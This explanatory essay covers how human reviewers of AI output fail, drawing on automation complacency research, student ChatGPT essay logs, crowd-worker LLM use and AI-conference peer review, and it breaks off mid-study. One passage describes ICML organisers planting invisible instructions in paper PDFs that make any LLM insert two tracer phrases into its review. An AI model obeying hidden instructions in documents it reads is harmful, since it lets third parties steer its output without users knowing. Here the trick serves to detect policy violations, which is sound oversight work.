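# Shallow human review of AI output: what automation complacency research predicts and how to measure it

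## What a reviewer of AI output does, and how review can fail

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check the system's outputs or actions and have the power to reject or correct them. A reviewer is the person who checks an output and then accepts, changes or rejects it. Law and industry both rely on reviewers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. According to Langer, Lazar and Baum, it requires the people who do this work to interpret outputs correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to trust the system too much, and override or stop it when necessary. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns in its briefing on automated decisions that merely adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, often because the organisation has set the role up badly or the human has too little control over the system.

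Psychologists and engineers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, worried about the same problem in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. They have repeatedly found that people watching an automated system miss failures they would have caught while doing the job by hand. A reviewer of AI output resembles those operators mainly in overseeing a system that is right most of the time. But unlike a cockpit gauge reading, AI output can come with fluent text supporting it, and the reviewer can set the work aside and return to it later, which a pilot cannot do in flight. How far the older findings apply to AI review depends partly on the kind of reviewing.

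### Four kinds of review

Some checking happens while a model is still in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, raters compare answers to the same prompt. Their comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers, and the developers then tune the chatbot towards answers that score highly (*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). A rater who prefers a wrong answer nudges the chatbot towards similar answers.

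*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed participants a query with two responses side by side and had them choose among five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and a change of taste is not carelessness, but the result suggests that raters doing this kind of review are hard to grade because there is often no agreed right answer. The work is also slow. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query took about 419 seconds, or seven minutes, per pair.

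Approving an agent's actions is much quicker. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands or editing files, and some agents ask permission before a step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this in its manual mode. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and skip further prompts for commands of that form, approve it and switch to automatic mode, or refuse. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day. Fewer developers now face that many, because since August new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have sent actions to an automated classifier unless the user has chosen otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

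Reviewing finished code means judging a whole piece of work at once. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects, an author proposes a change as a pull request, which displays the lines added and removed, and somebody else reads it before it joins the project. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, can write the change and ask for a review. In *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub instructs users to check such a pull request thoroughly. Where a project requires approvals, the approval of the developer who gave Copilot the task does not count, and another reviewer has to approve. That reviewer can be Copilot itself if the project lets its approvals count towards the required number, a setting that is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Human reviewers of code have particular trouble with silent defects, which are errors that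 pass visible checks such as automated tests and show only on closer examination.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist looks at the scan, decides whether the tool is right, and changes the tool's report if it is wrong. The paper classes this as real-time oversight and distinguishes it from slower work, such as developers watching for a decline in a model's accuracy across many patients.

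### The steps of one review

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides, intervenes if necessary, and returns to monitoring. For monitoring to succeed, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The scheme suits a control room, where the warning sign is often a reading on a screen. A reviewer of prose or code may have no warning sign to notice until they look for one, and they will look only if they have thought of a specific possible problem. It therefore helps to divide a single review into smaller steps. The reviewer attends to the output, thinks of what could be wrong with it, gathers evidence that would reveal the fault, interprets that evidence, and decides.

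Suppose an AI system summarizes a bus company's 40-page annual report in one paragraph that includes the sentence "Ridership rose 18% last year, to 2.6 million journeys." The total is right, but the percentage should be 8%, because a table on page 23 shows 2.41 million journeys for the year before. A reviewer has to approve the paragraph before it goes to the city council.

The review can fail because the reviewer reads only the opening line, scrolls to the end and clicks "approve". A more conscientious reviewer might read every sentence, fix a comma and soften an adjective, but never consider whether the numbers match the report. The edits make that review look diligent. A third reviewer might question the 18% figure but not compare it with the report, and instead reread the paragraph, which is internally consistent, or ask the same AI system whether the figure is correct.

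A reviewer can also misread the evidence by searching the report for "18%", finding it on page 9, and taking the match as confirmation, even though the figure there describes only the airport route. Or a reviewer may find the table, work out the 8%, and still approve the paragraph because the council meets in ten minutes and sending it back would mean missing the deadline.

The company's records would show the same thing in all five cases, that someone opened the paragraph and approved it. The time spent might reveal which reviewer scrolled to the end, but it would not distinguish the reviewer misled by page 9 from a careful colleague who had checked an accurate summary.

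### Complacency, bias and being out of the loop

Automation complacency is one of three established names in human factors research for failures of this sort. It means monitoring an automated system less than one should, so that its failures go unnoticed. The term comes from aviation, where it described crews who assumed that all was well and did not check. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The classic demonstration is a 1993 experiment with a simulated flight task. Someone who rarely looks at a nearly faultless system may be dividing their attention sensibly, so an observer can call it complacency only after settling how much checking the job required.

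Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A reviewer with this bias may look directly at the output and think about it, yet still give contrary facts too little weight, or never look for them, because the system has already supplied an answer. Langer and colleagues note that the AI Act uses the term more loosely, to mean over-trust in AI outputs.

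The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been watching a task instead of doing it are worse at detecting failures and at taking over. They lack current knowledge of the situation and, after long enough, lose some of the skill. A programmer who has let an agent write a module for three weeks may read its next change attentively and sceptically and still not know that it relies on a function the agent recently rewrote.

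Complacency mostly affects the steps of attending to the output and gathering evidence. Automation bias acts a little later, when the reviewer does not think of what could be wrong, does not look beyond the recommendation, or interprets ambiguous evidence in its favour, as with the 18% on page 9. Being out of the loop makes it harder to imagine the likely faults, interpret the evidence, and repair the work after rejecting it.

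Complacency, automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem overlap. A reviewer who approves an AI summary without opening the original report has monitored too little and has also let the summary stand in for the evidence, and the outcome alone doesn't show which description fits better. Researchers had usually studied complacency and bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review proposed one model of attention to explain both. Complacency can also lead to the out-of-the-loop problem, because a person who seldom checks the work gradually loses track of it. The distinctions are still useful because the remedies ought to differ. More time and an order to check every figure should help a complacent reviewer, but would do much less for a programmer who has already lost track of the work.

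None of the three terms covers the reviewer who found the error but approved the summary to meet the deadline. Gaube and colleagues treat such cases as failed preconditions for intervention, because the reviewer may lack the authority or willingness to act, or acting may take too much effort or cause too much delay. They also point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. An experiment on attention would not detect this problem, even though the council receives the same wrong figure as it would if the reviewer had missed the error.

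### Counting what reviewers catch

Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the system did not point it out. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation from the system. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a real bleed that the CT tool did not highlight, and a commission error by ordering treatment for a harmless shadow that the tool marked as a bleed. In the bus summary, passing on the 18% is a commission error. If the annual report also warned that the company would run out of money by March, and the summary left the warning out, a reviewer who did not notice the gap would have made an omission error. Such gaps are hard to notice because nothing on the page prompts a check.

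Measuring review across many outputs requires counting. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain an error the reviewer should catch.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Sound output | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

The error rate is the share of outputs that contain such an error, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer catches, here 20 of 50, or 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, here 19 of 950, or 2%. False alarms are the reviewer's mistakes, so a radiologist who accepts a bleed that the tool reported wrongly has missed a faulty output rather than raised a false alarm. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 96.1%. Of the 961 accepted summaries,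 30 are still wrong, about 3%, compared with 5% before review.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. Psychologists use the theory to study tasks in which a person has to pick out a signal from noise. It is useful here mainly because it separates two things, how well reviewers distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily they reject any output. A reviewer who has just been scolded may reject more of everything, which raises both the hit rate (the share of faulty outputs rejected) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound outputs rejected) without making the reviewer any better at spotting errors. A hit rate reported without a false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret.

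The approval rate is the easiest of these numbers to obtain, and by itself it reveals very little. With *e* for the error rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the approval rate is

1 − *eh* − (1 − *e*)*f*.

In the example, a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of the summaries, and one who read none of them would approve 100%. Someone who rejected 39 summaries at random would have the same 96.1% approval rate as the reviewer in the table, but would catch about two of the 50 errors instead of 20.

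Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. They may well do so. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are evidently able to say no. But people can reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, and most commands are probably harmless. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, users could approve 97% of prompts whether they caught all, some or none of the dangerous commands.

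### The question for ordinary working conditions

The question is whether a reviewer's hit rate (the share of errors they catch) falls under ordinary working conditions, by how much, and whether anyone could tell from the logs. The natural baseline is what the same person catches with enough time, a single task and good reason to expect an error. Ordinarily, reviewers have long queues, few errors to find, other work waiting and limited time. The sociologist Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a 2025 newspaper report in which one rater of Google's AI answers said her time for each task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. This is one person's account, though other raters in the report also complained of tightening deadlines.

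*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and recommends recording completion times and re-examining unusually fast ratings. A related measure is dwell time, the time between an output appearing and the reviewer's first action on it. Outside researchers often have neither measure. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the RLHF datasets open to them typically contain the prompts, the answers and the rater's choice, but not time on task, breaks or workload.

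Logs from other settings are more detailed. For example, logs of students writing essays with ChatGPT show that a minority paste in its text and submit it almost unchanged. But even with logs this detailed, an organisation can't calculate a hit rate unless it knows which outputs were faulty. It can have experts re-examine a sample afterwards, or it can add planted errors to the outputs under review and count how many the reviewers catch.

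## Copy-paste work by students, paid raters and peer reviewers

The student logs come from *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (Jelson, Manesh and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment led by researchers at Virginia Tech. In it, 77 US college students each wrote an argumentative essay on a web page with two tabs. One tab held a text editor and the other the researchers' own copy of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5-turbo, the default model when they collected the data. The page logged every keystroke, deletion and paste, and every question to ChatGPT and its reply.

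The researchers adapted the task from the ACT, an American college admission test. Students read three opinions about machines replacing human workers, then had to argue for their own view and relate it to at least one of the three. The researchers suggested spending about 30 minutes and asked students to treat the essay as a class assignment that would count for a grade. But nobody graded the essays, and each student had a one-in-five chance of a $10 gift card regardless of the essay's quality. Students could use ChatGPT as much as they wanted, so pasting in its text didn't break any rules.

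*NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which presents the dataset from the experiment, reports that 15 of the 77 students (19.5%) submitted essays made entirely of ChatGPT text, while 26 kept none of ChatGPT's words.

The researchers call composing an essay by instructing ChatGPT "vibe writing", after "vibe coding", in which programmers let an AI system write the code. Students who write this way can still review the output fairly attentively. One student's 641-word essay was 87.1% ChatGPT text, but the student made 11 requests to get it. The student complained that a draft lacked a distinct point of view, supplied some argument to put in, and called the conclusion "a bit too whimsical".

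### Two ratios, and what they miss

To compare students, Jelson and colleagues count four kinds of words. HA is the number of words the student typed into the essay, and HD is how many of those the student later deleted. GP is the number of words the student pasted from ChatGPT, and GD is how many of those the student later deleted. The Human Contribution Ratio (HCR) is the share of the final essay that the student typed:

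HCR = (HA − HD) / ((HA − HD) + (GP − GD))

The Human Edit Ratio (HER) is the student's share of all the adding and deleting, with pasting as the only thing that doesn't count as the student's work:

HER = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

Suppose a student types 50 words and deletes 10 of them, then pastes 600 words from ChatGPT and deletes 20 of those. The final essay has 620 words, of which 40 are the student's, so the HCR is 40/620, or about 0.06. The student's typing and deletions total 80 words, out of 680 added or deleted, so the HER is 80/680, or about 0.12.

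The HER exists because the HCR doesn't count discarded work. A student who types a 400-word draft, has ChatGPT improve it, and replaces the whole draft with the 500-word result has an HCR of 0, the same as a student who pasted in a ready-made essay. The HER is 800/1,300 (about 0.62) for the first student and 0 for the second. But neither ratio measures reading. A student who pasted 600 words, read them twice and rightly found nothing to change would score 0 on both.

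The researchers plotted the students by their two ratios and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort them into four groups.

| Group | Students | Mean HCR | Mean HER | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Wrote the essay themselves |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Mixed their own text with ChatGPT's |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Pasted ChatGPT's essay and left it almost alone |
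| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 | Wrote a draft, then replaced it with ChatGPT's version |

Most students had an HCR near 0 or near 1, so the average of about 0.59 over all 77 describes few students other than the Collaborators. Vibe Writers finished faster than each of the other groups and felt less ownership of their essays than Lead Authors did. The 14 Vibe Writers are not the same set as the 15 students whose essays were all ChatGPT text, because a student who drafted an essay and then replaced every word of it can be classed as a Drafter.

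Two of the researchers, who both teach writing-intensive courses, watched a handful of sessions using the replay tool that comes with the dataset. Some sessions matched their group. For example, Participant 77, a Vibe Writer, gave ChatGPT the assignment and a brief "personal view", then pasted the finished essay in one block and didn't edit it.

Participant 26 was a Collaborator according to the ratios, but the replay showed that the student started from a ChatGPT draft, adopted the opinion ChatGPT had picked, and made small changes of style. The instructors thought these changes might be an attempt to make the essay look independently written. The ratios also didn't reflect some of the help that students had received. Participants 47 and 57 were both classified as Lead Authors, although participant 47 took ideas from ChatGPT's answer to the assignment before writing the essay alone, and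 participant 57 asked for a complete essay and used it as a reference without pasting any of it. Participant 54, a Drafter, wrote three paragraphs unaided, but a ChatGPT version replaced them, and the student simply accepted a new idea it contained.

These are two teachers' readings of a few sessions, and the researchers did not grade the essays, so the study can't show whether the pasted ones were worse. It does show that how much a student edits doesn't always match how much they think. Participant 26 edited a good deal but decided little, while the student who disliked the whimsical conclusion did the reverse.

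### When grades or pay depend on the result

Students have little reason to try hard on an ungraded essay for a small raffle, and they appear to paste much less in real courses. *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes* (Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues, 2026) studied six writing classes whose teachers gave students ChatGPT Plus, taught them how to use it, and let AI text make up as much as half of each major assignment. In 290 prompts from the chat logs they shared, students asked ChatGPT to revise text (24.5%) or explain something (23.8%) more often than to write something (18.6%). AI had written 8.2% of the words in the 50 papers the researchers collected, and about half the students had used no AI text.

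The 18.6% is close to Virginia Tech's 19.5%, but one is a share of prompts and the other a share of students, and somebody who asks for an introduction may never use it. The course figures probably also make the students look better than they were. Students were trusted to mark AI text themselves, only 50 of the 89 enrolled agreed to take part, and the researchers were their teachers. The teachers had also discussed drafts with each student in person, which makes it harder to hand in an essay one hasn't read.

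Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran a more controlled test. In supervised computer labs, 211 undergraduates learned an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it in up to 35 minutes, knowing that their performance would affect their earnings. Half the labs allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those labs used it. The researchers classified these users from their ChatGPT logs. Only 9% had it do the work, while 61% worked with it and 27% did some of both.

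Pay may well explain part of the difference from Virginia Tech, but the labs also had proctors and a newer model, and Contractor and Reyes classified conversations, whereas Jelson and colleagues counted pasted words. The incentive did not stop delegation, since access to AI still raised by 22 percentage points the share of essay text that a detector flagged as AI-generated.

Karidi, Amir and Roll (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, collected a larger set of logs containing 15,887 messages that 821 students at the Technion in Israel had sent to AI tools during coursework. About 30% of the messages referred to an earlier AI answer, which gives some idea of how often students respond to what the AI tells them. These messages included questions about the answer's assumptions, which are a form of checking, and requests to reword it, which may not be.

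### Crowd workers

Crowd workers do small online tasks, usually for a fixed price each, so they earn more per hour by finishing sooner. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early attempt to estimate how many of them used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for such tasks, $1 each to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. They then trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human ones and ran it on the 46 summaries they received. It labelled 21 as synthetic at its normal threshold and 15 at a strict one, giving an estimate of 33–46%. Keystroke logs gave the estimate some support, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. The sample was very small, though, and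 the 95% confidence interval around the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated the rate of LLM use at around 30%. Asking workers not to use LLMs and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half. But workers who had been asked not to use LLMs included fewer of the keywords that carried the essential information.

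More recent figures depend heavily on the platform used to recruit participants. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and searched the logs for signs of LLM use, such as pasted answers. They flagged under 10% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, and over 80% on MTurk. When they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use. Each condition had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not confirm who had used an LLM.

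Every participant in that survey had an approval rate above 98%, meaning that the people who commissioned and reviewed their earlier tasks had accepted nearly all of the work. Either the MTurk workers had behaved quite differently on those tasks, or many reviewers had accepted pasted answers without noticing or minding.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies contained answers that evidently involved an LLM, including the line "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Xu and Malkin treat the 45% as an upper bound because it is based on copying and pasting, which people also do for other reasons. Fully automated respondents seem rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a comparison of survey platforms in which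 only MTurk stood out, with chatbots apparently completing 16% of its responses.

Careless paid work also predates ChatGPT. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman, who has researched the problem for more than ten years, blames people rather than bots for most of the bad data. Some workers who now paste from an LLM would presumably have clicked at random before.

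All these workers were writing summaries or answering surveys. The raters who compare chatbot answers for RLHF matter more for AI training. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) singles out preference labels and toxicity ratings as the work where LLM use is most worrying, because the buyer is paying specifically for human judgement. LLM use would also be harder to detect there, because a rater who asks ChatGPT which answer is better and then clicks "B" leaves no pasted text to examine, only the click and perhaps a record of having switched tabs.

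A rater who consults an LLM is not necessarily cheating, either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large preference dataset whose annotators were openly allowed to use search engines and leading LLMs while checking answers. For pairs with an objectively better answer, the project ran LLM checks in advance to save time for the annotators, who generally still read the responses. An outside buyer of such labels would have trouble telling whether a rater used the LLM's check as evidence or copied its verdict.

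### Peer reviewers at two AI conferences

Peer reviewers are a better comparison than students for people who review AI output, because peer reviewers are experts who judge whether a research paper deserves publication. Plenty of evidence is also available, because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews.

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran an AI-text detector over the reviews for ICLR 2026. The detector classed 15,899 (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. ICLR let reviewers use LLMs for spelling and grammar, but having one write the whole review could breach its code of ethics. Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in a striking number. As a sensible control, it also ran the detector on reviews from 2022, nearly all of which predate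 ChatGPT, and the detector classed no human review as fully AI-generated.

A control of that kind shows that the detector rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI, but not how well it separates reviews that an LLM invented from reviews that an LLM rewrote. Much of the 21% depends on that distinction. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's tool with a new detector on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's tool classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews that an LLM had refined, while the new detector classed 5% and 61% that way. Nobody knows the true figures, but the two detectors' estimates were closer for the share of reviews with no AI involvement, at 44% and 34%.

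*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared Pangram's labels with authors' complaints about the reviews they received. In 58 cases, authors had accused a particular reviewer of using AI to generate the review, and Pangram had independently classified 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. This is good evidence that Pangram detects blatant cases, but weak evidence about the total number of AI-generated reviews, since authors complain about reviews with invented references and may never notice AI text that was pasted in carefully.

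Emi also found that reviews containing more AI text gave papers higher scores. He argues that scores would not change if reviewers were only using AI to polish their own opinions, so they must be using it to judge the papers too. That is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't show it. Reviewers who know or care less about a topic might both score generously and rely on an LLM for the wording.

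ICLR's organisers used detectors only to find suspicious reviews. They acted only if a senior researcher overseeing the paper then pointed to concrete faults, such as false claims or invented references. Penalties could include rejecting the reviewer's own submissions. This approach punishes bad reviews however they were written and leaves sound AI-written reviews alone.

For its 2026 conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the ban. For each paper, they drew two phrases from a list of 170,000 and added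 an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to an LLM and pasted the answer would usually submit the phrases too. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

The organisers found 795 such reviews, by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers.

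The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews at the conference. That total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use LLMs, so the rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The trick also misses anyone who rewrites the text enough to lose the phrases, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers think it may have caught only the most careless cases. It therefore gives a minimum for how often reviewers pasted an AI judgement with little change.

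The trap caught only 51 of the 506 reviewers in more than half of their reviews. Some of the others may have pasted more often than it detected, but many seem to have written some reviews themselves and pasted others. If so, a reviewer's good work early on is limited evidence about what they did just before the deadline.

### How far the comparison with students holds

An essay assignment is meant to make the student think, so it fails if ChatGPT does all the work, even if the essay is excellent. A reviewer of AI output, however, has to judge work that already exists. When most of that work is sound, a perfect reviewer and someone who has read nothing will have nearly the same edit ratio. The Virginia Tech study therefore gives no estimate of how many reviewers approve without looking.

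The pasted peer review is a closer parallel, because the work being skipped is the judgement itself. Its equivalent in AI oversight is a reviewer who asks a second AI system whether the first one got it right and forwards the answer. That might catch more errors than a tired human would, but the organisation believes it has a human check when it has none. It may also believe that it has several independent opinions. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* found that LLM-assisted summaries were good but very similar to each other. If three raters all ask the same model, their agreement is worth little more than one vote.

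Incentives also differ. The Virginia Tech students, whose reward was a raffle ticket, gained nothing from a better essay and saved perhaps 20 minutes by pasting. Crowd workers and raters on piece rates earn more by working faster. An employee reviewing AI output typically earns the same salary however carefully they read, but has other work waiting and may have a quota. The employee may also have to deal with the consequences of a missed error, which gives them a stronger reason to read carefully than the students had. For example, a developer who approves a faulty change might have to fix it in the middle of the night.

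Accountability has a limited effect. ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers rejected, yet 506 reviewers pasted AI output after agreeing not to. They may have thought they were unlikely to be caught. Careless approval of AI output is often unlikely to be caught too, because an approval contains no hidden phrases and most approved outputs turn out fine.

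Lack of skill doesn't explain much of the copying either. Jelson and colleagues found that students with less confidence in their writing asked ChatGPT for more help with wording and corrections, but were no more likely to ask it for whole passages or essays. They suspect motivation or time pressure instead. The ICML reviewers were qualified, and most of those caught seem to have reviewed some of their papers properly. Skill matters more once a reviewer is actually checking the output. A student can tell that a conclusion about automation sounds whimsical without knowing the subject, but spotting a wrong drug dose or a subtle bug takes expertise.

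The students also wrote only one essay each, whereas a reviewer may see hundreds of outputs from the same system, most of them correct, and has time to learn that checking seldom reveals an error.

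## Why people monitor less when a system is usually right

A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 outputs has some reason to spend less time on the 51st, particularly if other work is waiting. Human factors researchers explain automation complacency in much the same way. People have limited attention, and when a machine seems to be handling one task well, they give more attention to their other tasks, so a complacent person may still be working hard. Trust also contributes, because people who expect the machine to be right see less need to check it. Parasuraman and Riley call this excessive reliance misuse of automation. They list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect how well people monitor it.

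### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two experiments that tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the first, which *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described, 24 adults did three tasks at the same time. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, moved fuel between tanks by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges for faults.

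Participants always did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand, while a computer program monitored the gauges. A fault made a gauge's pointer move away from its usual position. The program usually detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

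Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block for half the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For another group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. On average, the program left each group the same number of faults to find.

People using the constant program caught 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for people using the variable one. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. Both groups had done similarly well when they watched the gauges without the program, so differences in ability don't explain the gap. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

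In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every fault whether or not the program's reliability varied. They could evidently see the faults and knew what to do about them. Detection fell sharply only when people had other tasks and the program's reliability stayed constant.

The results fit less neatly with the idea that people relax because a system is usually right. Participants whose program caught 56% of faults did no better than those whose program caught 87.5%, even though they had less reason to trust it. This surprised the experimenters, although they had expected changing reliability to keep people alert. They based that expectation on the psychologist Ellen Langer's theory that people form a view of something when they first meet it and don't reconsider while it keeps behaving the same way.

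*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found a similar pattern among 96 people, who each monitored several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They detected fewer failures when their workload was high, but reliability made little difference. But Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people monitored worse as reliability rose. High workload is therefore the better established cause of poor monitoring. It is less certain that reviewers would look less carefully merely because an AI system's error rate had fallen from 2% to 0.5%.

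These experiments also had far more failures than a reviewer of good AI output would see, since even the better flight program missed one fault in eight. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to ordinary reviewing by using automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. Only about half of the people who had several tasks noticed the failure, and they were less likely to notice it if it came late in the session.

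Most participants in this research were not professionals, but expertise doesn't remove the effect. In a simulator study described in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, qualified pilots who also had other flying tasks missed more engine faults with an automated warning system than without one. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the tool when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to notice the conflict than when they had no tool.

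### Looking without noticing

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it, as one would expect if their attention had moved elsewhere. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, describes an experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, so that the automated task was where people were already looking. People using the constant program still missed its failures.

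Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the gauges on the joystick task, so that people steering the target were looking straight at them. Participants still caught fewer faults with the automation than without it. They were looking at the pointers but apparently not thinking about what the readings meant. The eye-tracking results in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* are consistent with this. Participants divided their gaze fairly evenly among the displays, regardless of how reliable each one was, and still missed failures.

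A company could force reviewers to scroll through a whole document before the "approve" button becomes active. That would stop reviewers from skipping to the end, but it would do little about those who look at a claim like "Ridership rose 18%" while thinking about an email.

In the 2019 experiment, people also failed to detect the automation's misses, or problems it overlooked, about 2.5 times as often as they failed to detect its false alarms. A false alarm directs the person to something they can examine. If the same holds for AI review, a programmer will be more likely to dismiss an AI system's mistaken bug report than to find a bug it did not report.

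### How much trust explains

Researchers have had trouble linking complacency to what people say about their trust. Prinzel reports that a questionnaire on people's general tendency towards complacency only modestly predicted poor monitoring. People's trust in a machine typically falls when it malfunctions and recovers if it then works properly for a while. Whether they rely on it also depends on their workload, skill and confidence in doing the job themselves. Parasuraman and Riley found that these influences interact, and that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation and when.

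Trust could still matter even if questionnaires measure it badly. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes a feedback loop in which someone skips a check, nothing goes wrong, and they become a little more willing to skip the next one. This can happen without the person deciding that the machine is trustworthy. A developer might sincerely say that coding agents often make mistakes, and still approve the next command without reading it because the last 30 did no harm. Asking reviewers how much they trust an AI system is therefore a poor substitute for testing which errors they catch.

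### The case against complacency

Thackray and Touchstone had looked for complacency in an earlier experiment, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), and largely failed to find it. They had 40 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Half the students had a computer aid that was meant to alert them when two aircraft on the same flight path were at the same altitude. The aid caught 22 of 24 such conflicts, missing one early in the session and one near the end.

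The 20 students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, while the 20 without it caught 36 of 40 on the same events. Students with the aid took longer to spot the early conflict, averaging 28.2 seconds compared with 14.1. For the late conflict, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, which is not a significant difference.

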